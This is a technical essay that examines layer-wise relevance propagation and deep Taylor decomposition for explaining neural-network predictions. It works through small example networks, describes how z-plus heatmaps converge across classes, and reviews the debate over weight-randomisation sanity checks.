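The networks f and g have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) both output 1, but the rescale rule assigns (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. A network that computes f − g always outputs zero, yet the rule assigns −0.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. LRP-0 is invariant here, assigning (3, −1) for both f and g, but these values add up to 2 instead of 1.

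The two methods that meet every axiom evaluate the whole network repeatedly instead of dividing relevance layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

### An exact gradient can still explain badly

LRP-0 has the best record of the four LRP rules in the table, but it is only as good an explanation as gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where the gradient fails. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so gradient × input assigns nothing to its only input. None of the four LRP rules avoids this problem, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with doing so. Each rule multiplies by the activation of the lower neuron, which is zero here, so all the relevance goes to the bias.

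Thresholds cause the opposite error. For ReLU(x − 9), an input of 8.99 gets a relevance of 0 and an input of 9.01 gets a relevance of 9.01, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.01.

Multiplying by the input also means that a pixel with value zero never receives relevance, even if it belongs to a black object. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they used a small image classifier to explain pictures of a dark plane, horse and ostrich. Dark pixels got little credit when the baseline was all black, but a large share of it when the results were averaged over 1,000 random training images used as baselines.

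Shrikumar and colleagues tested gradient × input on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG, two short patterns. In one correctly classified sequence that they show, gradient × input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. This is a single example that they chose, but the network used leaky ReLUs, for which LRP-0 equals gradient × input, so LRP-0 would have missed GATA too. In large image networks the gradient is also noisy, which is one reason practitioners use LRP rules that depart from it.

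## Does Taylor expansion justify the local steps?

The chain rule does not justify a propagation rule that departs from the gradient, so such a rule needs another justification. The original LRP paper did not derive its rules, and Montavon and colleagues, who had all worked on that paper, conceded that the choice among possible rules had been mainly heuristic. They developed deep Taylor decomposition in 2015, with a journal version in 2017, to supply the missing theory. They took backpropagation as their model because it passes numbers backwards by a simple procedure and computes exactly a quantity defined for the whole function.

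The theory rederived existing rules. For example, it fixed the α and β of the alpha-beta rule at the values that give the z-plus rule. People had tuned both until the heatmaps looked right.

### Choosing a root means choosing a rule

The theory starts from a single active ReLU neuron, whose activation is z = Σ_j a_j·w_j + b. Start at the neuron's actual input, pick a direction v, and move back along it until the sum reaches zero. This gives the root point

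ã_j = a_j − t·v_j, with t = z / Σ_i v_i·w_i

A first-order expansion at this root assigns input j the relevance w_j·(a_j − ã_j). Inserting the formula for the root gives the propagation rule:

share of the neuron's relevance that goes to j = v_j·w_j / Σ_i v_i·w_i

The Taylor expansion is exact because the neuron is linear between the root and the input. The neuron's slope jumps at the root itself, so Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, expand at a nearby point where the activation is still infinitesimally positive.

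The table shows five directions applied to the neuron h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) from the small network. At (3, 1), h1 = 5.

| Rule | Search direction | Direction at (3, 1) | Root | Relevance of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | the weights | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 4 and 1 |
| LRP-0 | the input | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 6 and −1 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | the input, doubled where the weight is positive | (6, 1) | (0.27, 0.55) | 5.45 and −0.45 |
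| z-plus | the input where the weight is positive, otherwise zero | (3, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 5 and 0 |
| z-B, values from 0 to 4 | the input minus the least favourable input | (3, −3) | (1.33, 2.67) | 3.33 and 1.67 |

The z-B rule is for pixels, whose values lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h. The least favourable input has the lowest value wherever the weight is positive and the highest wherever it is negative, which is (0, 4) here. The root lies between that point and the actual input, and the share of input j is proportional to

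x_j·w_j − l_j·w_j⁺ − h_j·w_j⁻

where w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Under this rule a black pixel with value zero can receive relevance, which gradient × input never allows.

Montavon and colleagues choose a rule based on the values a layer's inputs can take. They use w-squared where any real number is possible, z-plus for activations after a ReLU, and z-B for pixels. This criterion excludes roots that no actual input could reach, but it rarely leaves only one. For example, all five roots in the table have coordinates between 0 and 4, so each would be a permissible input to h1.

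We can solve the formula for the point that gives each input j a chosen relevance r_j, which is ã_j = a_j − r_j/w_j. This point is a root of h1 as long as the chosen relevances add up to 5. An even split of 2.5 each corresponds to the root (1.75, 3.5), and a split into −95 and 100 corresponds to (50.5, 101). At a single neuron with nonzero weights, every conserving split therefore comes from a Taylor expansion at some root. Requiring non-negative relevance still allows every split between (5, 0) and (0, 5).

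The domain criterion does exclude some rules. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 splits the 5 into 10 and −5. This split would need the root (−2, −4), which is outside the domain because ReLUs never output negative numbers. In the supplement to their 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues compared the original LRP rules with the derived ones and found that the original rules gave sharper heatmaps, with less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The best α and β varied between networks, whereas the derived rules gave similar heatmaps across them. They left explaining the sharper heatmaps to future work.

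### What the proofs cover

Montavon and colleagues prove their results for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, whose activations add up to the output. The output's only root without negative activations is the point where every hidden neuron is zero. A Taylor expansion at this point gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation. That relevance is therefore the output of a ReLU neuron, so the single-neuron rules apply without approximation.

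For these networks, Montavon and colleagues prove that the w-squared, z-plus and z-B rules are consistent, meaning they conserve relevance and never produce a negative value. This follows because each rule's shares are non-negative and sum to one.

It also requires that no bias is positive. For example, ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, but its only input contributes negatively, so z-plus has no input to assign the relevance to. With a zero or negative bias, an active neuron always has at least one input that contributes positively. Trained image classifiers have positive biases. For CaffeNet and GoogleNet, Montavon and colleagues treated these as extra neurons that absorb relevance. In their later tutorial, Montavon, Samek and Müller advise forcing biases to be zero or negative during training.

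The proofs don't cover cancellation, which caused the trouble earlier. In the cancelling network, h2 enters the output with a weight of −1, but in the proofs' networks every hidden neuron has a weight of 1, so none can cancel another. Consistency is also a weak property, since the even heatmap has it.

### The step to deep networks

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance depends on how all the layers above divide relevance, so it no longer equals the neuron's activation and is a complicated function of the activations one layer below. Expanding this function requires a manageable formula for it. Montavon and colleagues propose two, which they call relevance models.

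The "training-free" model assumes that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a constant positive factor:

R_k = a_k·c_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·(w_jk·c_k) + b_k·c_k)

This is again a ReLU neuron, with its weights and bias multiplied by c_k. The factor c_k cancels when we compute the shares, so all the single-neuron rules still apply.

For the argument to continue downwards, the relevance one layer below must have the same form. Under z-plus it is R_j = a_j·c_j, with

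c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ · (a_k / Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺) · c_k

This factor is positive but not constant, because changing a_j changes both a_k and the sum in the denominator. Montavon, Samek and Müller argue that it is nearly constant, since the influence of a_j is "diluted by two nested sums". They give no bound on the error.

The theory assumes here that the local steps are independent. Moving from the actual activations to a root also changes the upper layers' activations, and therefore how those layers would divide relevance. Treating the factor as constant means ignoring this change.

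Treating the factor as constant can give the wrong answer in the cancelling network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1), and the output is h1 − h2. At (10, 1), h1 is 11 and z-plus gives it a relevance of 1, so its factor is 1/11, or about 0.091. If x1 rises to 11, h1 rises to 12 and its relevance is still 1, so the factor falls by less than 0.01, to 1/12, or about 0.083. The constant-factor model instead predicts a relevance of 12/11, which credits x1 with an effect x1 does not have.

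The error comes entirely from the constant factor, not from the choice of root. For non-negative inputs, the true relevance of h1 is x2. Expanding this function at the origin, the root that z-plus uses, gives the correct attribution (0, 1). With a constant factor, the expansion at the same root gives (0.91, 0.09).

The change in the factor matters relative to the change in the activation. Here the factor falls by 8% while the activation rises by 9%. A sum of only one or two terms does little to dilute a change in one activation, whereas in a layer with thousands of neurons a single activation would have much less influence on the factor. But the dilution argument considers activations one at a time, and moving to the z-plus root lowers every activation with a positive weight at once.

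Under LRP-0, the factor is the gradient, so it is constant within a linear region of a ReLU network, but it can be negative.

### Learning the relevance model instead

The second proposal, the "min-max" model, is the small auxiliary model that learns to predict relevance from the activations below. It has a single layer:

predicted R_k = Σ_j max(0, Σ_i x_i·v_ij + e_j)

Training adjusts the weights v to minimise the mean squared difference between predicted and actual relevance. The bias e_j is never positive and depends on the relevance of neurons in higher layers. It keeps a unit off when no relevance in those layers matches the feature the unit detects. Because this model has the same form as the networks in the proofs, the rules apply to it exactly, and relevance is conserved except for the prediction error.

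A learned model could correct the relevance scores for the cancelling network. The relevance of h1 equals x2 on all non-negative inputs, so training on varied inputs would find the weights (0, 1) and assign all the relevance to x2. No lower-layer rule could do this from a single input's numbers, but the learned model also uses how relevance varies across many inputs. This works only if the training inputs vary enough to distinguish x1 from x2. If x1 were always ten times x2, the weights (0.1, 0) would fit just as well and assign all the relevance to x1.

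The independence assumption also partly remains. The biases e_j depend on the upper layers' relevance, which depends on the same activations, and Montavon and colleagues treat this dependence as weak. The relevance that the model is trained to predict also comes from applying z-plus in the layer above, so any error made there becomes part of the target.

Training is also a non-convex problem, so different runs can produce different explanations. Montavon and colleagues thought that someone who had spent weeks training a network should not have to train more models to explain it. They found that the trained and training-free models gave heatmaps of similar quality on handwritten digits, so they used the training-free model for CaffeNet and GoogleNet.

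### Layers do not widen the search

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, by Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf, analyses the theory without the constant-factor assumption. It defines each layer's relevance as an exact expansion of the relevance function above it, at a root that may depend on the layer's input. It then proves several results about every attribution this recursion can produce in a ReLU network.

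A Taylor expansion of the whole network needs a root in the same linear region as the input, and that region can be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't help, because the permissible roots at any layer still lie within the linear region of the part of the network from that layer up to the output. A layer's relevance function contains everything above it, so a change of slope higher up also limits the expansion lower down.

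The small network illustrates this if its output passes through a ReLU as well:

f = ReLU(2·h1 − h2), with h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

At (3, 1) the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, −3), as before. The neuron h1 reaches zero only where x2 is twice x1. With positive inputs, the output can't be positive there, because it is positive only where x1 is greater than x2. Every root in the earlier table therefore lies outside the linear region, except LRP-0's root at the origin, which lies on its edge. At the other four roots, both the output and its gradient are zero.

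The z-plus search keeps x2 at 1 and lowers x1 too far, from 3 to 0.5. The output already reaches zero at x1 = 1, where h1 is still 1. Below that, h1 has no relevance left to explain, but the search continues until h1 itself is zero.

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a constant factor could be a correct local approximation if the roots stay within the linear region. This is right for LRP-0, but z-plus needs a stronger condition. In the cancelling network, all positive inputs lie in one linear region and the z-plus root is on that region's edge, yet the factor still varies enough to reverse the attribution.

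### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose that each layer's root stays fixed when its input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole recursion then reduces to

R_i = ∂f/∂x_i · (x_i − x̃_i)

apart from a constant term, where x̃ is the root at the input layer. With x̃ = 0, this is gradient × input. The reason is that a neuron's relevance is a slope times the distance from its root. If the root doesn't move, the derivative of that relevance is just the slope, and the next expansion down uses only the derivative. The roots of the hidden layers therefore drop out, and the slopes multiply to give the ordinary gradient.

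In the small network, the reference (0, 0) gives (9, −3), the same result as LRP-0, and the reference (2, 2) gives (3, 3), the same result as the nearest root of the whole network. Sixt and Landgraf argue that this undermines the theory's purpose, because Montavon and colleagues wanted something more stable than the gradient. Montavon, Samek and Müller had already described the special case for ReLU networks without biases, where the root is extremely close to zero on the line from zero to the input.

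If the roots can move with the input, choosing a different movement for each neuron can produce any attribution. Take a neuron with activation a = 5 that passes straight to the output, and expand the output around a reference value r. The definition that Sixt and Landgraf use does not require the output to be zero at r. A fixed reference of r = 1 gives the neuron a relevance of a − r = 4, which rises by 1 for each unit increase in a. A moving reference of r = 1 + 10·(a − 5) also equals 1 at a = 5, so the relevance is again 4, but it falls by 9 for each unit increase in a. The next layer down multiplies its attributions by this slope, so they have the opposite sign and are nine times as large as with the fixed reference.

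No LRP rule uses this freedom. The z-plus root moves with the input, but the constant-factor model ignores how this affects the layers below, so the rule always gives one definite answer. The proof is evidence against the claim that the theory singles out certain rules, since an absurd attribution would have an equally good derivation. Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which are the only attributions that satisfy a particular set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

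They also considered replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with no separate linear regions. Any root would then be permissible. But each layer's expansion differentiates the result of the expansion in the layer above, so a network with n layers needs derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how such high-order derivatives behave.

### A test of the roots

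Sixt and Landgraf then checked where the roots lie in practice. They built an untrained network with three layers of ReLU neurons, ten inputs and ten neurons in each hidden layer. The weights were random and no bias was positive. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1, computed the roots that the training-free rules imply, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

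For LRP-gamma with γ = 1, the gradients matched for 38.7% of the roots. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region, because a region with a different gradient may lie between them. At least 61.3% of the roots were therefore outside the permissible region. In 13.85% of cases, the root also had exactly the same network output as the input, so moving to it can't account for any of the output.

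The exact percentages are uncertain because the step from the input to the root depends on the neuron's sum in the derivation, but on its relevance in the pseudocode that Sixt and Landgraf publish. The two agree only if the relevance equals the activation. In the small network, z-plus gives h1 a relevance of 6, although its sum is 5. The derivation therefore puts the root at (0.5, 1), while the pseudocode would step past it to (0, 1). This doesn't affect the qualitative result, since the roots in the table follow the derivation and four of the five still leave the linear region.

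Sixt and Landgraf wanted to disprove a general claim, which takes only one counterexample, and an untrained network can provide it. The rules don't keep the roots inside the linear region, whether or not the network is trained. However, the percentages are weak evidence about trained image classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in those because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, but this is a worst-case argument, not a measurement. Montavon and colleagues also justified the layer-by-layer approach by the structure that networks acquire in training, such as hidden neurons that respond to a cat, and random weights have no such structure.

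The test also doesn't measure the quality of heatmaps. A root outside the linear region invalidates the derivation for that neuron, but the rule may still produce useful results for some other reason.

### How much the theory has to carry

An earlier paper, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), calls the theoretical foundation "inappropriate" because the same neurons receive nonzero relevance whichever class one explains. Even then, the amount each neuron receives can differ. In the small network, LRP-0 gives the inputs (6, −1) when we explain h1 and (3, 1) when we explain h2. The w-squared rule is also an exception to the claim, since it ignores activations and can give relevance to a neuron that is switched off.

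LRP's developers have described its theory in both stronger and weaker terms. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the 2019 chapter that introduced LRP-gamma, calls the procedure "theoretically justified" by deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf also quote a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, which says LRP's theory makes it "trustworthy and robust". Sixt and Landgraf's criticism applies directly to such statements, because the derivation does not guarantee that an attribution is correct.

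The claims are weaker in other passages. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues wrote that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to define some of them implicitly. A year later, Samek and colleagues wrote that no single rule suits every model and dataset. On this reading, the theory is a way to construct rules for new kinds of layers and make their reference points explicit. It can still do this if many roots are possible, but researchers then have to defend their choice of root on other grounds.

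Researchers continued to derive LRP rules from Taylor expansions after *A Rigorous Study* appeared in 2022. For example, *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) derives its rules this way, with root points that depend on each layer's input domain.

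## What goes wrong when local choices accumulate over many layers?

In the cancelling network, the method went wrong within two steps. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two widely used image classifiers, have 16 and about 50 layers with weights. Applying the same local rule through that many layers can erase the information about which output the heatmap should explain.

### A backward pass as a product of matrices

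Once the forward pass has fixed the activations, each backward step is linear, so doubling the relevance at the top doubles it everywhere below. We can therefore write a layer's shares as a matrix M, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower neuron. The entry in row j and column k is s_jk, the share of k's relevance that goes to j. The whole backward pass is then

R_input = M_1·M_2·…·M_n·R_output

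For a given image, the product of the M's is one fixed matrix. Its column k is the heatmap for one unit of relevance on output neuron k, so the heatmap for another class is in another column.

Under z-plus, every entry in a layer's propagation matrix is zero or positive, and without biases every column sums to one, so each step mixes relevance without subtracting any. For example, in a network with two neurons per layer, the first neuron might send 0.6 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.4 to the second, while the second neuron sends 0.4 to the first neuron below and 0.6 to the second.

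| Layers passed | Relevance started on the first neuron | Relevance started on the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The gap between the two starting points shrinks fivefold per layer. Each neuron sends at least 0.4 of its relevance to each neuron below, so 0.8 of the relevance goes to the same places wherever it started, and only the remaining 0.2 depends on the start. After ten layers the gap is about 0.0000001, close to the rounding error of the single-precision numbers that most networks use.

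A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column. Once the product has rank one, the choice of output can only change the scale or the sign of the heatmap, and software usually rescales heatmaps before drawing them. The heatmap still depends on the weights near the input and on the image, because the shares depend on the activations. If we add a bottom layer with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for one neuron and 0.7 and 0.3 for the other, the last row of the table becomes (0.801, 0.199) and (0.799, 0.201), and the new layer determines almost the entire pattern.

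The similarity between two outputs' heatmaps can be accurate. If all the weights are positive, z-plus is the same rule as LRP-0, and similar heatmaps mean that the two outputs respond to the inputs in nearly the same way. The similarity can be misleading in networks that use negative weights to tell classes apart, because z-plus leaves those weights out of its matrices.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when their neurons send relevance to entirely different inputs. Dense layers meet these conditions because every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. In convolutional layers, each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image, so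 distant neurons share no inputs. Convergence then happens first among the channels, the different feature detectors at one location, and spreads across the image only as patches overlap. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so how close a particular network comes to rank one has to be measured.

### How far real networks converge

To measure this, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers and ran the backward pass from there. They repeated this with different random numbers and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at each lower layer. A similarity of 1 means that the two results differ only in scale, despite their different starting points. They tested a six-layer network for small images, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images per network and five random vectors per image.

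They tested LRP and several other methods that alter backpropagation. One was guided backpropagation, which passes the gradient back but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Another was PatternAttribution, which estimates from data which part of a neuron's input carries signal. All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For z-plus, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

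The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged too, although its matrices contain negative entries, which the theorem doesn't cover. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each neuron has n contributions of equal size, half of them positive and half negative, in random positions. Each positive contribution gets a share of 2α/n and each negative one −2β/n. Each layer then multiplies the difference between two relevance vectors by about (α + β)/√n. With 900 contributions, the factor is about 0.03 for z-plus, 0.1 for α = 2 and 0.3 for α = 5. Under LRP-0 the denominator is the net sum, which is typically only about √n times the size of one contribution, so the shares are much larger and the difference need not shrink. Trained weights aren't random, but the ordering agrees with Sixt and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16, where α = 5 converged less strongly than the common settings. They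 also report that large enough values of α and β prevent convergence but make the heatmaps noisy.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine measure separately at each location. A value of 1 means that the mix of channels at that location is fixed, but the total relevance there can still vary with the output. Their comparison of whole heatmaps is therefore more direct evidence. For each image, they compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of visual resemblance that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

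LRP-0 did not converge because it is gradient × input, and the gradient keeps the negative weights. DeepLIFT keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance, but a negative weight moves relevance from one total to the other. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this movement, DeepLIFT converged as well. They concluded that an attribution needs negative relevance to stay sensitive to the output. They also disputed the claim in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that the class insensitivity comes from the way LRP treats ReLUs and pooling layers.

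Few people had noticed the problem because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the usual test images contain a single object, so a heatmap that marks the object looks right whichever class it explains. The problem may also do little harm in some applications. For example, a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans may rely on local, low-level features, with no competing object in the image.

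### Randomising the weights

Sixt and colleagues also ran a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). An explanation of a trained network should change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. The cascading version of the test randomises the output layer, then the layer below as well, and so on down to the input, comparing the heatmap with the original each time. Another version randomises only one layer. A separate test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heatmaps with those of the properly trained network.

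Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient passed the tests and guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation produced images that looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Its heatmaps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had learned random labels. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code had kept these heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random, but they confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores the last layer.

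Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient × input, with mixed results, but do not list LRP among their methods. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs almost at once, so the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to zero. When the signs were ignored, the outline of a bird remained visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Multiplying by the input puts the image into the heatmap whatever the gradient is. The same must hold for LRP-0 in ReLU networks.

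For z-plus, Sixt and colleagues found an SSIM close to 1 on VGG-16 even after randomising convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap, as expected from a rank-one product, so they also computed the SSIM with the heatmap inverted and kept the higher score.

### The dispute over the test

Several of LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which begins with a contradiction between two kinds of test. Using three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the regions to which each explanation method assigned the most relevance and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test, even though guided backpropagation does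 badly on tests that randomise the model's weights.

Binder and colleagues blamed part of the contradiction on SSIM, which includes the covariance between the two heatmaps. Two unrelated patterns have a covariance of zero, and they proved that this gives the lowest expected SSIM as long as the covariance can't be negative. A method that draws fresh random numbers for every heatmap would therefore pass the test with almost perfect marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods score well partly because they are noisy.

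Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers filter out a patch of lake, no upper layer can respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNets, skip connections also copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so it was reasonable for the explanation to stay similar too.

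Large activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are random. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of neurons, one with activations at least K times as large as the other's. For groups of equal size and K = 10, their formula implies that when the large group contributes positively to a random neuron, the small group contributes at least as much no more than about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the explanation, even if the layers above have random weights.

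These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, which is all that Binder and colleagues conclude. They accept that an explanation should respond to the parameters, and would use the test only to check whether it responds at all. Their arguments do not explain why heatmaps for different classes are nearly identical, because the network keeps its trained weights in that comparison and noise can't produce a high SSIM. The LRP heatmaps that they analyse in detail also use signed rules in the dense layers near the output, so they provide little evidence about z-plus applied throughout. On photographs of a single object, a heatmap can do well in the blurring test by finding the object, without distinguishing between classes.

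Other critics doubted that the test isolates the effect of the parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit in images that contained both. Guided backpropagation marked the object the network had to name and produced visibly different heatmaps for a random network, so it passed. Whether a method fails can therefore depend on the task. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that a partly randomised network may still make meaningful predictions, in which case the method is not at fault for giving a similar explanation.

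Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions randomises the layers from the input upwards and averages the heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, which removes much of the gradient's noise. Gradient-based methods then scored worse, while z-plus barely changed. This supports the complaint about noise, but noise explains little of the gap between methods. The largest difference in SSIM fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

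Their other version avoids comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the relevance values into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and checks whether the entropy rises after complete randomisation:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A positive score means the heatmap became less orderly, as Hedström and colleagues would expect for a network that has lost what it learned. But the histogram discards positions, so the score doesn't measure whether the heatmap still marks the same places.

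More recent papers still find that some LRP heatmaps correlate with the originals after the network is randomised. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), heatmaps from SplitLRP, a variant that first rewrites the network as a difference of two convex functions, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 for LRP-epsilon on a fully randomised VGG-16. On a vision transformer, it reports 0.45 for the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, the highest of all the methods there.

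*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the routes that relevance takes, by treating the backward pass as a set of random paths from output to input and measuring how much two sets of paths overlap. Randomizing the top layer alone makes the routes differ strongly from those in the trained network, even where the heatmaps remain similar. The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. Paths that start on different neurons are different paths, so their overlap is zero, yet after three layers they deliver nearly the same relevance, (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). The difference in routes does not help a user who sees only the heatmap, and the paper says that the heatmaps still fail.

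### When signed scores grow instead

Allowing negative shares avoids the convergence but introduces another problem. Suppose each neuron in the two-neuron layers takes 1.5 times the activation of the neuron directly below it and subtracts 0.5 times the other. With an input of (1, 1), every activation is 1, and the LRP-0 shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The table shows how one unit of relevance from the first neuron is passed down under both sets of shares.

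| Layers passed | Shares 0.6 and 0.4 | Shares 1.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (4.5, −3.5) |
| 10 | (0.50000005, 0.49999995) | (512.5, −511.5) |

Each row still sums to one, so both columns satisfy conservation. With the signed shares, the gap doubles at every layer, which makes the starting point easier to identify. But after ten layers, more than 500 of positive relevance and more than 500 of negative relevance cancel to leave a total of 1. These numbers are correct as derivatives, since LRP-0 equals gradient × input. They describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, and many of the large terms change if a neuron switches off at a nearby input.

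In a large image classifier, the result is a heatmap of scattered positive and negative specks. The cause is gradient shattering, in which the gradient varies so quickly from one input to the next that it resembles noise. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) shows LRP-0 heatmaps on VGG-16 for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" in one photograph. The noise covers much the same areas for both classes, so a person can hardly tell the two heatmaps apart, although their values differ.

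### Different rules at different depths

A composite is meant to avoid both failures by changing rules between the output and the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a recipe that practitioners had already settled on by looking at heatmaps. LRP-epsilon or LRP-0 is used for the dense layers near the output, where signed shares help distinguish the classes. The alpha-beta rule, with α equal to 1 or 2, is used for the convolutional layers, where LRP-0 would produce noise. At the input, the recipe often uses the flat rule, which splits relevance evenly. The order matters because the alpha-beta rule limits noise in the lower layers but fails to keep relevance on the object when used in the upper ones.

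Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the box annotators drew around the object. They multiplied this fraction by the image's area divided by the box's area, so that a small object counts for more and an even heatmap scores 1. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, where many images show several classes, and VGG-16 on 50,000 images from ImageNet, each labelled with one class.

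| Method | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2 and the flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite with z-plus in the convolutional layers | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| z-plus throughout | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Even heatmap | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Replacing z-plus with LRP-0 in the dense layers alone raises the score by 79% on Pascal VOC but by only 6% on ImageNet. This would make sense if z-plus marks every object in the picture, which matters little when there is only one. But the two results also come from different networks, which may account for some of the difference. LRP-0 does much better on CaffeNet, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to its having fewer layers (13 against 21, by their count).

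The weighting by size makes the differences look large. Without it, 71.4% of the best composite's positive relevance falls inside the box on ImageNet, compared with 71.0% for guided backpropagation and 69.9% for z-plus. Using this measure also means assuming that the classifier relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by replacing each pixel of either the object or its surroundings with the dataset's average colour at that position. Replacing the object lowered the class score more.

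Sixt and colleagues also tested composites and found that they only postpone the convergence. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16's upper layers mainly changed how bright each region of the heatmap was, while the fine structure within each region stayed the same. The signed rules in the dense layers determine how much relevance each region of the last convolutional layer receives, and from there down the alpha-beta rule spreads it in nearly the same pattern whatever the class. Such a heatmap can highlight the cat rather than the dog, but it is much weaker evidence of which details of the cat the classifier used.

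ResNet-50 gains less from a composite. It averages each channel over the whole image just before its single dense layer. The gradient passed back through this average is the same at every location, so the top of the network can do little to favour one region. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, where a few overlapping patches can mix relevance across the entire image. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite still converged globally on this network.

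### Comparing one class with the others

Contrastive methods don't change how relevance passes through the lower layers. Instead, they subtract what the classes' heatmaps have in common. Contrastive LRP, from *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computes one z-plus heatmap for the class of interest and another for all the remaining classes together. It scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive part. If the two heatmaps are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), the result is (0.008, 0). After rescaling for display, the first input appears at full brightness and the second doesn't appear at all.

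The heatmap now depends on the class, but it shows only the 0.8% of relevance that survived the mixing. That share shrinks with every further layer, and after ten layers of the example it would be about as large as the rounding error. Sixt and colleagues therefore think the subtraction does not solve the convergence problem.

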